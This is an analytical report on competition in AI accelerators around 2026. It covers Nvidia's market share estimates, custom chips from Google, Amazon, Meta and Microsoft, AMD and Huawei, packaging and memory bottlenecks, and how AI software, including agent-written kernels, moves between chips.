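Microsoft began using its second accelerator, Maia 200, in January 2026, about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Microsoft says the chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than its best existing hardware. In October it announced Maia 300 and plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this Microsoft's biggest bet yet on its own chips, according to 郑's article *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

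Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, which run finished models for Facebook and Instagram, and it plans a new version roughly every six months. It trains its largest models on Nvidia chips and has agreed to buy millions of them. This division of work is common because running finished models at this scale repeats a few known programs, which suits a specialised chip, while researchers who train new models keep changing what they run.

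OpenAI has no chip business, so it signed an agreement with Broadcom in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators, with the first due in the second half of 2026. Broadcom and its smaller competitor Marvell handle about 95% of joint design work on custom accelerators. A customer that hires Broadcom gets engineers who have worked on seven generations of TPUs, and Broadcom can spread the cost of its chip-stacking and networking technology over all its customers. Those customers therefore avoid part of the problem that RISC workstation makers had with small volumes.

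Broadcom took in $8.4 billion from AI chips, including networking chips, in the quarter to February 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. It expects more than $100 billion from them in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

### AMD

AMD sells GPUs to anyone, as Nvidia does, so it has none of the advantages of a company that buys its own chips. It needs a profit margin and a sales force, and its customers have to move their software to its chips. It does offer large buyers a second supplier, a benefit that phone makers also valued in Arm's licensees.

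In the second half of 2026 AMD began shipping Helios, its first complete rack of AI chips, to customers including Meta, OpenAI and Oracle. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that buyers were switching to AMD's chips even before Huang left Nvidia, and gives the example of Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company with 25 data centres.

The research firm Futurum puts AMD's share of data-centre GPUs at about 4.5%, compared with 95% for Nvidia. AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and Nvidia expects growth of about 75% in its next financial year. AMD's GPU sales will probably grow faster than its total revenue. Even if they tripled while Nvidia's grew 75%, AMD's share would reach only about 7.5%.

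### Four market shares

Estimates of Nvidia's share differ mainly because they count different things.

| Nvidia's share | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Data-centre GPUs (Futurum, late 2026) | TPUs, Trainium and every other accelerator that is not a GPU |
| About 90% | Accelerators sold, usually by value | Some or all of the chips that companies make for themselves |
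| About 70% | AI chips, including custom ones (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) | No details given |
| 65% | Computing capacity from chips sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, end of 2025) | Microsoft's and Meta's own chips, and early TPUs |

The 95% figure compares Nvidia with AMD and gives almost no information about Google. The 90% figure has no single clear source, but a rough sum of 2025 spending comes close to it. Nvidia's revenue from computing products, excluding networking, was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, or about $148 billion a year. Broadcom took in about $13 billion for custom accelerators. Amazon's 1.1 million new Trainium2 chips, at $4,000 each, cost about $4 billion, and Futurum's ratio would give AMD about $7 billion. Nvidia's share of the $172 billion total is 86%.

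Nvidia's share of computing capacity is lower than its share of spending because other chips provide more computing per dollar. At Epoch's prices, Google gets nearly three times as much peak speed per dollar from a TPU as Nvidia's customers get from a Blackwell GPU. Counting each dollar of the $17 billion spent on custom chips three times lowers Nvidia's share from 86% to 72%. Including Huawei's chips would lower it further. So Nvidia's high prices explain most of the gap between 90% and 65%, and both figures can be right.

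### How Epoch counts, and where the series misleads

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had supplied 65% of cumulative capacity by the end of 2025 and Google 18%. Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied most of the remaining 17%. Few of these companies publish the number of chips they make, so Epoch estimates it by dividing revenue by price. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's computing revenue between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides by reported prices.

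Epoch's method can be checked against Huang's figures of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025. It gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

Epoch's TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's AI revenue, which was about $20 billion in 2025. About 65% of that came from accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of those, or about $12 billion. That would buy 1 million Ironwood chips at $12,000 each or 2.9 million sixth-generation TPUs at $4,100 each, so the number of chips depends on which ones Google bought. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different assumptions, and its 18% is the middle of a wide range. Its first estimate for Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then announced 1.4 million.

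Nvidia's share starts near 100% in Epoch's series because the series includes hardly any other chips at first. It counts Nvidia's chips from 2022, TPUs from 2023, and Trainium and Huawei chips from 2024, although Google had been installing TPUs for seven years by 2022. If TPUs made up a fifth of capacity in 2022, Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 65%, a drop of 15 points instead of the 35 in the series.

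The figure for the end of 2025 is much more reliable. Nvidia's computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 and ten times that in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, so the missing early chips are a small part of the 2025 total.

Epoch's published shares stop at the end of 2025 because it considered its data for early 2026 incomplete. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips would grow 44.6% in 2026 and GPUs only 16.1%, which would give custom chips 27.8% of AI servers. The forecast was most likely too low for GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier, so if the number of GPUs had grown by only 16%, revenue per GPU would have had to rise by 80%. Nvidia's newer systems do cost more, but probably not that much more.

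### What a good design cannot replace

A company with a better chip still has to get it made, and in 2026 the bottleneck was often packaging. An AI accelerator consists of one or more processor chips and several stacks of HBM, which TSMC mounts side by side on a layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. Tom's Hardware considers this a tighter limit than TSMC's capacity to make the chips themselves. It gives these figures for who had reserved the 2026 capacity:

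| Company | Wafers of CoWoS capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 595,000 | 60% |
| Broadcom (for Google and others) | 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | 105,000 | 11% |
| All others | about 140,000 | 14% |

Nvidia's 60% is close to its share of computing capacity in Epoch's series, which uses quite different evidence. AMD's 11% is more than twice its share of GPU sales, which suggests it has room to grow, though it may use some of that capacity for other products. Startups compete for the remaining 14% with Amazon, Microsoft and everyone else.

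Memory is the other scarce part. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia committed to buying up to $160 billion of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The main suppliers are Samsung, SK hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*). Nvidia's total supply commitments then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which cites the company's filing. Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold that quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at the same rate, or much less if sales keep growing.

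Nvidia also pays suppliers to add capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six companies for packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the boards that carry finished chips), with the new capacity arriving in 2027 and 2028. In November Nvidia announced wider commitments with partners including Amkor, Foxconn and Kinsus (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*). Intel once had a similar advantage from factories it owned, whereas Nvidia pays for capacity at its suppliers with cash that smaller rivals don't have. Nvidia would still owe the money if demand fell.

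Networking matters because a large model runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If a system spends 70% of its time on arithmetic and 30% on moving data, doubling the chips' arithmetic speed cuts the total time to 35 + 30 = 65% of the original, so the system is only about 1.5 times as fast. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) argues that cloud companies increasingly choose between complete systems, weighing network speed, memory, power and cooling along with the GPU.

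Nvidia's main product is now a rack of 72 GPUs. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies got the newest version, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

This protects Nvidia from startups much better than from its big customers. Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in one system, and Amazon puts 144 Trainium3 chips in one. Both companies had been building data centres for many years before they designed an accelerator.

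### Huawei

Because of American export rules, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Huang estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. In the previous three months, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of the H20, a weakened chip it designed for China.

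Huawei filled much of the gap. Epoch estimates that its Ascend chips overtook Nvidia's during 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make about 805,000 Ascend chips that year, and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Manufacturing holds Huawei back. It cannot use TSMC, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes its main chip, the 910C, on an older process. Tom's Hardware puts the yield at around 20%, so about four in five chips don't work. The Chinese market is also small. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

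Nvidia lost this market to a government decision, so the loss is weak evidence about whether incumbents can absorb a rival's design. The loss may still matter later, as a protected home market did for Japan's transistor makers, because Huawei's customers must now write software for its chips, with little else to buy.

### Erosion or growth

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive (Nvidia). Five days later the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, 103% more than a year before, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

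Those results support the view that Nvidia leads a market that is growing faster than its rivals can take it. Nvidia's sales can rise even as its share falls. If its share of new computing fell from 65% to 50% while the market tripled, it would still sell 2.3 times as much as before. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's real protection is the systems, software and supply chain it has built around the GPU. Kress argued in August that governments, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses make up a large market beyond the hyperscalers and have no interest in custom chips. Nvidia now sells these buyers a prefabricated data centre that can be running 14 days after delivery.

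The same results also contain evidence that Nvidia's position is eroding. Sales to hyperscalers, the customers with chips of their own, were $60.1 billion, and other data-centre sales were $47.5 billion. Those other sales had grown 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71% and fell from 69% to 56% of the data-centre business. Some of the difference comes from new buyers. But Google and Amazon also rent and sell their chips to the AI companies and businesses that Nvidia is counting on for growth.

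On present evidence, Nvidia still leads the market but has lost part of its largest customers' business. Intel was in roughly the same position in PCs after losing Apple, but Apple accounted for less than a tenth of PC sales, while the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing.

If the loss is serious, it should affect prices before sales, because a customer with a working chip of its own can demand a discount even if it never switches. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. A price cut of about 12% would have that effect, but so would a 13% rise in costs, and memory has become much more expensive.

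## Moving AI software between chips, 2020 to 2026

A buyer can use a rival chip to bargain with Nvidia only if the buyer's models run well on that chip. Several layers of software lie between a model and the hardware, and Nvidia's lead varies from layer to layer.

Researchers write most models in PyTorch, a framework that Meta created. A line such as `y = x @ w` multiplies two matrices without naming a chip. PyTorch checks which device holds `x` and runs the multiplication kernel supplied by the device's maker. If the maker has not supplied one, the program stops or sends that step to the CPU. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operations, so a new chip needs many kernels before it can run any PyTorch model.

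Running kernels one at a time also wastes memory bandwidth. To compute a × x + b, a multiplication kernel reads x and writes the product, and then an addition kernel reads the product back. A compiler combines the two steps into one kernel that reads and writes once.

Serving a finished model to many users requires two more layers of software. A serving engine, usually the free program vLLM or SGLang, groups users' requests and stores each conversation's KV cache. A communication library moves data between chips when the model is too large for one chip.

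| Layer | Examples | Nvidia's advantage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, Google's JAX | Developers usually write and test new models on Nvidia chips |
| Compiler | PyTorch's Inductor, Google's XLA | Small, since AMD shares Inductor and Google has its own compiler |
| Kernel libraries | Nvidia's cuDNN, AMD's AITER | More tuned kernels, and sooner after a new model comes out |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | New models and features work on Nvidia first, with more testing |
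| Communication | Nvidia's NCCL, AMD's RCCL | Large, since Nvidia designs the links, switches and software together |

PyTorch 2, released in March 2023, narrowed Nvidia's lead in the compiler layer. Users turn on its compiler, `torch.compile`, with one line of code. It records the operations a model carries out, combines them where it can and, on a GPU, writes the kernels in Triton, which also runs on AMD's chips. When PyTorch's developers tried it on 163 open-source models, it worked on 93% of them and made training 43% faster on average on Nvidia's A100. They also set out to break PyTorch's 2,000 operations down into about 250 simpler ones, so that fewer kernels would have to be written for a new chip. Specialists still write the kernels that matter most for speed.

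### The hardware lottery

Software can also influence which models researchers invent. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the computers and software of its time, whether or not it is the best idea available.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs handled the matrix multiplications badly, and the popular AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited rule-based programs. Neural networks became widely accepted only after researchers began running them on gaming chips (GPUs). In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

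Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas even harder to try. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from any angle, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because those chips had no fast kernels for the networks' unusual operations.

If Hooker is right, Nvidia's protection from rivals extends to future software. Researchers mostly try their ideas on Nvidia GPUs, and the ideas that run well there are the ones that spread. Rival chips then have to run models that people chose partly because they suited Nvidia's.

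A model designed on GPUs can leave much of a TPU idle. A transformer splits its attention step into parallel slices called heads. In Meta's Llama 3 8B each head is 128 numbers wide, but the grid of multipliers in Google's Ironwood TPU is 256 wide, so half the grid sits idle during those multiplications (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss has heads 64 wide, which leaves three-quarters of the grid idle. A GPU multiplies in much smaller tiles, so a developer who tests only on GPUs has no reason to avoid a width of 64.

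There are two good objections to the argument. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates researchers on methods that already work on the machines they have. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also shape the hardware. Nvidia, for instance, added matrix units and short number formats in response to the needs of neural networks.

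Hooker also concedes that nobody can rerun history to see whether a failed idea would have won on other machines. Capsule networks may have had other faults, and neural networks lacked not only fast chips but also, until about 2009, large labelled image collections. The evidence that hardware has caused better ideas to fail is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence that details such as the width of an attention head drift towards what the dominant chip does well, and a rival has to do extra engineering as a result.

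### Counting what breaks

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how much software fails on another chip. They picked about 65 functions from each of three frameworks: the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran each function's own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | On the TPU |
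|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on the TPU. Speed was a bigger problem, since 81% of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One function that sorts a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

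These slowdowns probably exaggerate what a user would have seen. PyTorch then ran on TPUs through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which collects operations and compiles them before running them. A test of one small function gives the compiler nothing to combine, and compiling may take much longer than the calculation. The failures are harder to explain this way, but the chip did not cause them. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

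Mince and colleagues used PyTorch 1.12, which predates the new compiler, so their figures are out of date. They are still the best measurement of what researchers faced when the current boom began. A PyTorch user who moved to TPUs in 2022 had a good chance of losing functions their program depended on.

### AMD catches up and falls behind again

AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis published the results of five months of training tests on AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's H100 and H200. On paper the AMD chip had more memory and a higher peak speed, and it cost less to own, but software bugs kept it from reaching that speed. Shan and colleagues recall that SemiAnalysis then thought AMD had no chance of closing the gap, and that dozens of AMD engineers were working through its bug reports.

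By July 2026 they thought AMD had a great chance, provided it could build its new racks on schedule and give its programmers enough GPUs for testing. AMD had moved its improvements into the standard version of vLLM, so customers no longer needed a separate one. In March, new kernels had made the large model Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times faster within 30 days.

AMD has also made its hardware more like Nvidia's. The new MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, which removes one reason converted CUDA kernels ran poorly on AMD chips. Its memory layout also resembles that of Nvidia's Hopper. A challenger can make it easier for customers to switch by copying the leader, much as Compaq did with the IBM PC, but AMD's changes made its own MI355X kernels obsolete.

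An update to a serving engine can change how chips rank, so a single test soon goes out of date. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark that runs continuously on hundreds of chips, and SemiAnalysis renamed it InferenceX in February 2026. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the third version, released on 24 August. This version replays 393 recorded sessions of programmers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas earlier versions sent each chip separate requests of a fixed length. A session can last hundreds of turns and grow to a million tokens, so results depend heavily on how well the software stores and moves KV caches.

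| Model | AMD's software | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Standard | Matched the B200 on cost until 21 August, then fell behind |
| GLM 5.3 | Standard | Up to 5 times the cost per token at 150 tokens a second per user |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Standard | Less than a twentieth of the performance at 90 tokens a second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | Standard | Far behind |
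| Kimi K3 | AMD's own engine, ATOM | Cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 racks when an answer may take 40 to 60 seconds |

The hardware can't explain a range this wide, because AMD's chip was the same in every row. AMD's large gains on Qwen3.5 in the spring came on the older, simpler test, and AMD was far behind on AgentX with the same model. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single requests. Until a recent release, AMD's software also lacked a function for copying many pieces of memory at once, which a serving engine needs when it moves old conversations out of the GPU.

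The GLM result supports Huang's boast that rivals could not win even with free chips, at least for one model at one speed. If AMD's cost per token is five times Nvidia's, free chips would make AMD cheaper only if chips accounted for more than four-fifths of the cost of owning and running them. Quilici and colleagues calculate that power, buildings and other running costs would have made AMD's tokens more expensive than Nvidia's even with free chips. But SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* cautions that the gap was measured on standard software at one point in time. With ATOM, AMD beat Nvidia's racks on cost for part of the range on the same model.

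Few customers use ATOM, because it lacks features they need. An update to vLLM by Nvidia and the startup Inferact put the B200 ahead on DeepSeek. Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs serve Kimi K3 badly because nobody has tuned kernels for that combination, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

### TPUs for PyTorch users

Google took longer to make TPUs convenient for PyTorch users. After PyTorch/XLA it tried TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX ones, but the translation caused its own problems. In April 2026, *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) announced a replacement that makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, so a program can select a TPU much as it would a GPU. Google and Meta released the code together on 20 October (Simpson, *Introducing TorchTPU*, 2026). Amazon opened a public test of similar software for Trainium at the same time, according to EconoTimes'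 *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

TorchTPU covers only the upper layers of the software. The fastest kernels are still specific to TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, though programmers can reuse kernels they wrote for the older software. Google spent hundreds of engineering hours tuning Qwen3.5, its first model on the new system, and much of that work consisted of small savings. In one case, engineers merged two transfers between chips into one and saved 80 microseconds per layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so the change saves 4.6 milliseconds on every pass through the model, compared with the 10 milliseconds between tokens for a user who receives 100 tokens a second.

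On 7 September, Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside test of Ironwood, which used the unreleased version of TorchTPU. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the newer B300. Ironwood was slower than the Nvidia chips at most settings, but its tokens cost less because the chip costs less per hour.

The test favoured Google in some ways. Google chose and tuned the model, and all the chips used 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot, and they keep the lead when they do, with some loss of answer quality. Nvidia's racks also do better when one group of chips processes the prompt and another generates the answer. In the middle of the range they were about 30% ahead of Ironwood, which had no finished software for splitting the work this way. Even so, Google's software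 had been in development for much less time than CUDA and was already good enough to make the TPU cheaper for one popular model.

The hourly costs show how much slower a chip can be and still compete. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* lists them for large buyers who own their chips. An outside buyer's cost for Ironwood can be calculated from the speed and cost comparisons in Ibarra and colleagues' test.

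| Chip | Cost per hour | Speed needed to match the B200's cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 | 100% |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 87% |
| Ironwood, outside buyer | about $1.21 | 70% |
| Ironwood, Google itself | $1.03 | 60% |

Google can therefore compete with much worse software than AMD can. An outside buyer of TPUs breaks even at 70% of the B200's speed, while AMD's customers lose money if software slows their chips by more than 13%. These are SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, and the prices that large customers negotiate may be lower. AMD, for example, has promised OpenAI and Meta share options that could repay the full price of their chips.

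### Kernels written by AI

Agents that write code could reduce the engineering work that Google and AMD have had to do by hand. Meta has a strong reason to try them, because it runs more than 1,500 advertising models on chips from Nvidia, AMD and its own MTIA line. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a description of Meta's system that the company updated in July 2026, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks for each kernel on each kind of chip. New chips arrive every 12 to 18 months, and much of the work then has to be repeated.

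Missing kernels cause more trouble than slow ones. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare data. If a chip lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta has to run that step on separate CPU servers or postpone using the chip. In one case, using separate CPU servers raised the time within which 99% of requests finished from 61 to 97 milliseconds. The extra network traffic added 10 to 20 milliseconds of that.

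KernelEvolve treats writing a kernel as a search. An engineer describes the operation, and a language model drafts several versions. The system compiles each one, checks its output against a known correct answer and measures its speed. It then picks a promising version, gives the model the error messages or timings and asks for a better one, repeating until it reaches a limit. It also looks up documentation as it goes, which matters most for MTIA because Meta's private manuals were not in the model's training data.

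KernelEvolve solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of AI-written GPU kernels. When Stanford researchers introduced the test in early 2025, the best models wrote a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch's own for less than a fifth of the problems. The two scores are not directly comparable, because KernelEvolve's counts only correctness. KernelEvolve also wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of chip, 480 in all. At two weeks each, these would have taken one expert more than 18 years. The real time saved is smaller, because many of the 480 are simpler than the kernels Meta's experts spend weeks on, but Meta says work on its production kernels has also fallen from weeks to hours.

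The results on speed are less clear. Some of KernelEvolve's kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's standard versions, but that is the best case against a default not tuned for the purpose, and it does not show how the kernels compare with an expert's. KernelGenBench found a drop in speed on chips other than Nvidia's, which suggests that agents without Meta's private documentation do much worse on less common hardware.

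Agents can also get a whole serving system running on a different chip. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to move the company's own software for serving Claude to AMD chips, according to Shan and colleagues. Anthropic later took three days to prepare the MI355X for one model. The company has excellent engineers and early access to its own models, so an ordinary customer should not expect to do the work as quickly.

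At Meta, portable languages have already replaced CUDA for new work. The company has more than 8,000 Triton kernels and is adding more quickly, while its number of CUDA kernels has stopped growing.

### Does cheap software leave Nvidia exposed?

Many investors and engineers conclude from these developments that competitors will soon match Nvidia's software and force it to compete on price. They reason that Nvidia's advantage consists largely of software and that AI is making software cheap to develop.

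Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thinks people who make this argument confuse the cost of matching today's software with the cost of matching the best software available later. Copying a web browser from the early 2000s now takes a tiny fraction of the original work, yet Google spends far more on Chrome than anyone spent on browsers then. A larger market makes each improvement worth more, so the leading company keeps paying for improvements. With AI, it can also spend in new ways, such as running more agents for longer or building better tests. Besiroglu is not optimistic about Nvidia's long-term prospects, mainly because its biggest customers are building substitutes, but he doubts that cheap software will cause its decline.

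Rough arithmetic supports the point about incentives. Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, so software that makes those chips 1% faster gives buyers the equivalent of $4.3 billion of extra hardware a year. If AMD's GPU sales are about a twentieth as large, the same improvement is worth about $0.2 billion to its buyers. If both companies have the same AI tools at the same price, Nvidia can justify spending about twenty times as much on each improvement.

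Agents also need chips to test on, a point implied by Besiroglu's argument but missing from the simpler one. Dozens of agents working for one engineer may each need a GPU server, or several for software that spreads a model over many machines. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's programmers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have. In July, AMD moved machines away from its vLLM team, and its automated testing got worse. One advantage for AMD is that its compiler and most of its kernels are open for agents to read and modify.

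The benchmarks mostly support Besiroglu on the race between chipmakers. AMD caught up with the B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then fell behind again after an update for Nvidia's chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a new engine called TileRT has roughly tripled the speed of one model on a B200 server, to 500 tokens a second per user. Rivals also have to match Nvidia's new hardware. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that early samples of Nvidia's latest rack produced five times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 rack on one model. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a much larger gain over the newer GB300, but that is Nvidia's own best result, measured per unit of electricity.

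However, a buyer only needs a rival's tokens to be cheaper, and the table of hourly costs shows that a sufficiently cheap chip can achieve this even if it is much slower than Nvidia's. If AI keeps Google's software within 30% of Nvidia's speed, outside buyers will save money on TPUs even if Google never catches up. Besiroglu's argument explains why Nvidia is likely to keep the best software, but it doesn't show that Nvidia can keep charging four times what its chips cost to make.

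How much this matters depends on who does the tuning. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google employ people who write kernels, and they run a few models on very large numbers of chips. Suppose moving one model to another chip takes 500 hours of engineering at $200 an hour, or $100,000, and cuts its cost per token by 19%, as in the Ironwood test. The work then pays for itself within a year if the company spends more than about $530,000 a year on that model. Anthropic spends so much more than that that it would have good reason to move even if the engineering cost a hundred times as much. It has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of AMD chips as well as its TPUs. Yicai reports that OpenAI has been advertising for engineers to work on TPU compilers, but OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it will buy TPUs.

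Most other companies never write a kernel. They install vLLM or SGLang, which volunteers and other companies usually tune for Nvidia's chips first. They therefore face the fivefold and twentyfold gaps on standard software and benefit little from AMD's good results with ATOM. AI has not changed this much so far, because a small company that used an agent to tune its kernels would still have to check the results and maintain the kernels after every update. Many of these companies avoid the problem by buying tokens from a provider, which chooses the chips and can afford specialists.

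Ordinary customers will have a real choice of chips when the standard serving engines support rival chips as soon as a new model comes out. AMD chips have some of this support. Ibarra and colleagues expect the maintainers of vLLM and SGLang to consider adding TPUs to the chips they support on release day, once TorchTPU is stable. Everyone who downloads the engine would then benefit from one company's tuning, and a business with no kernel engineers could choose a TPU on price.
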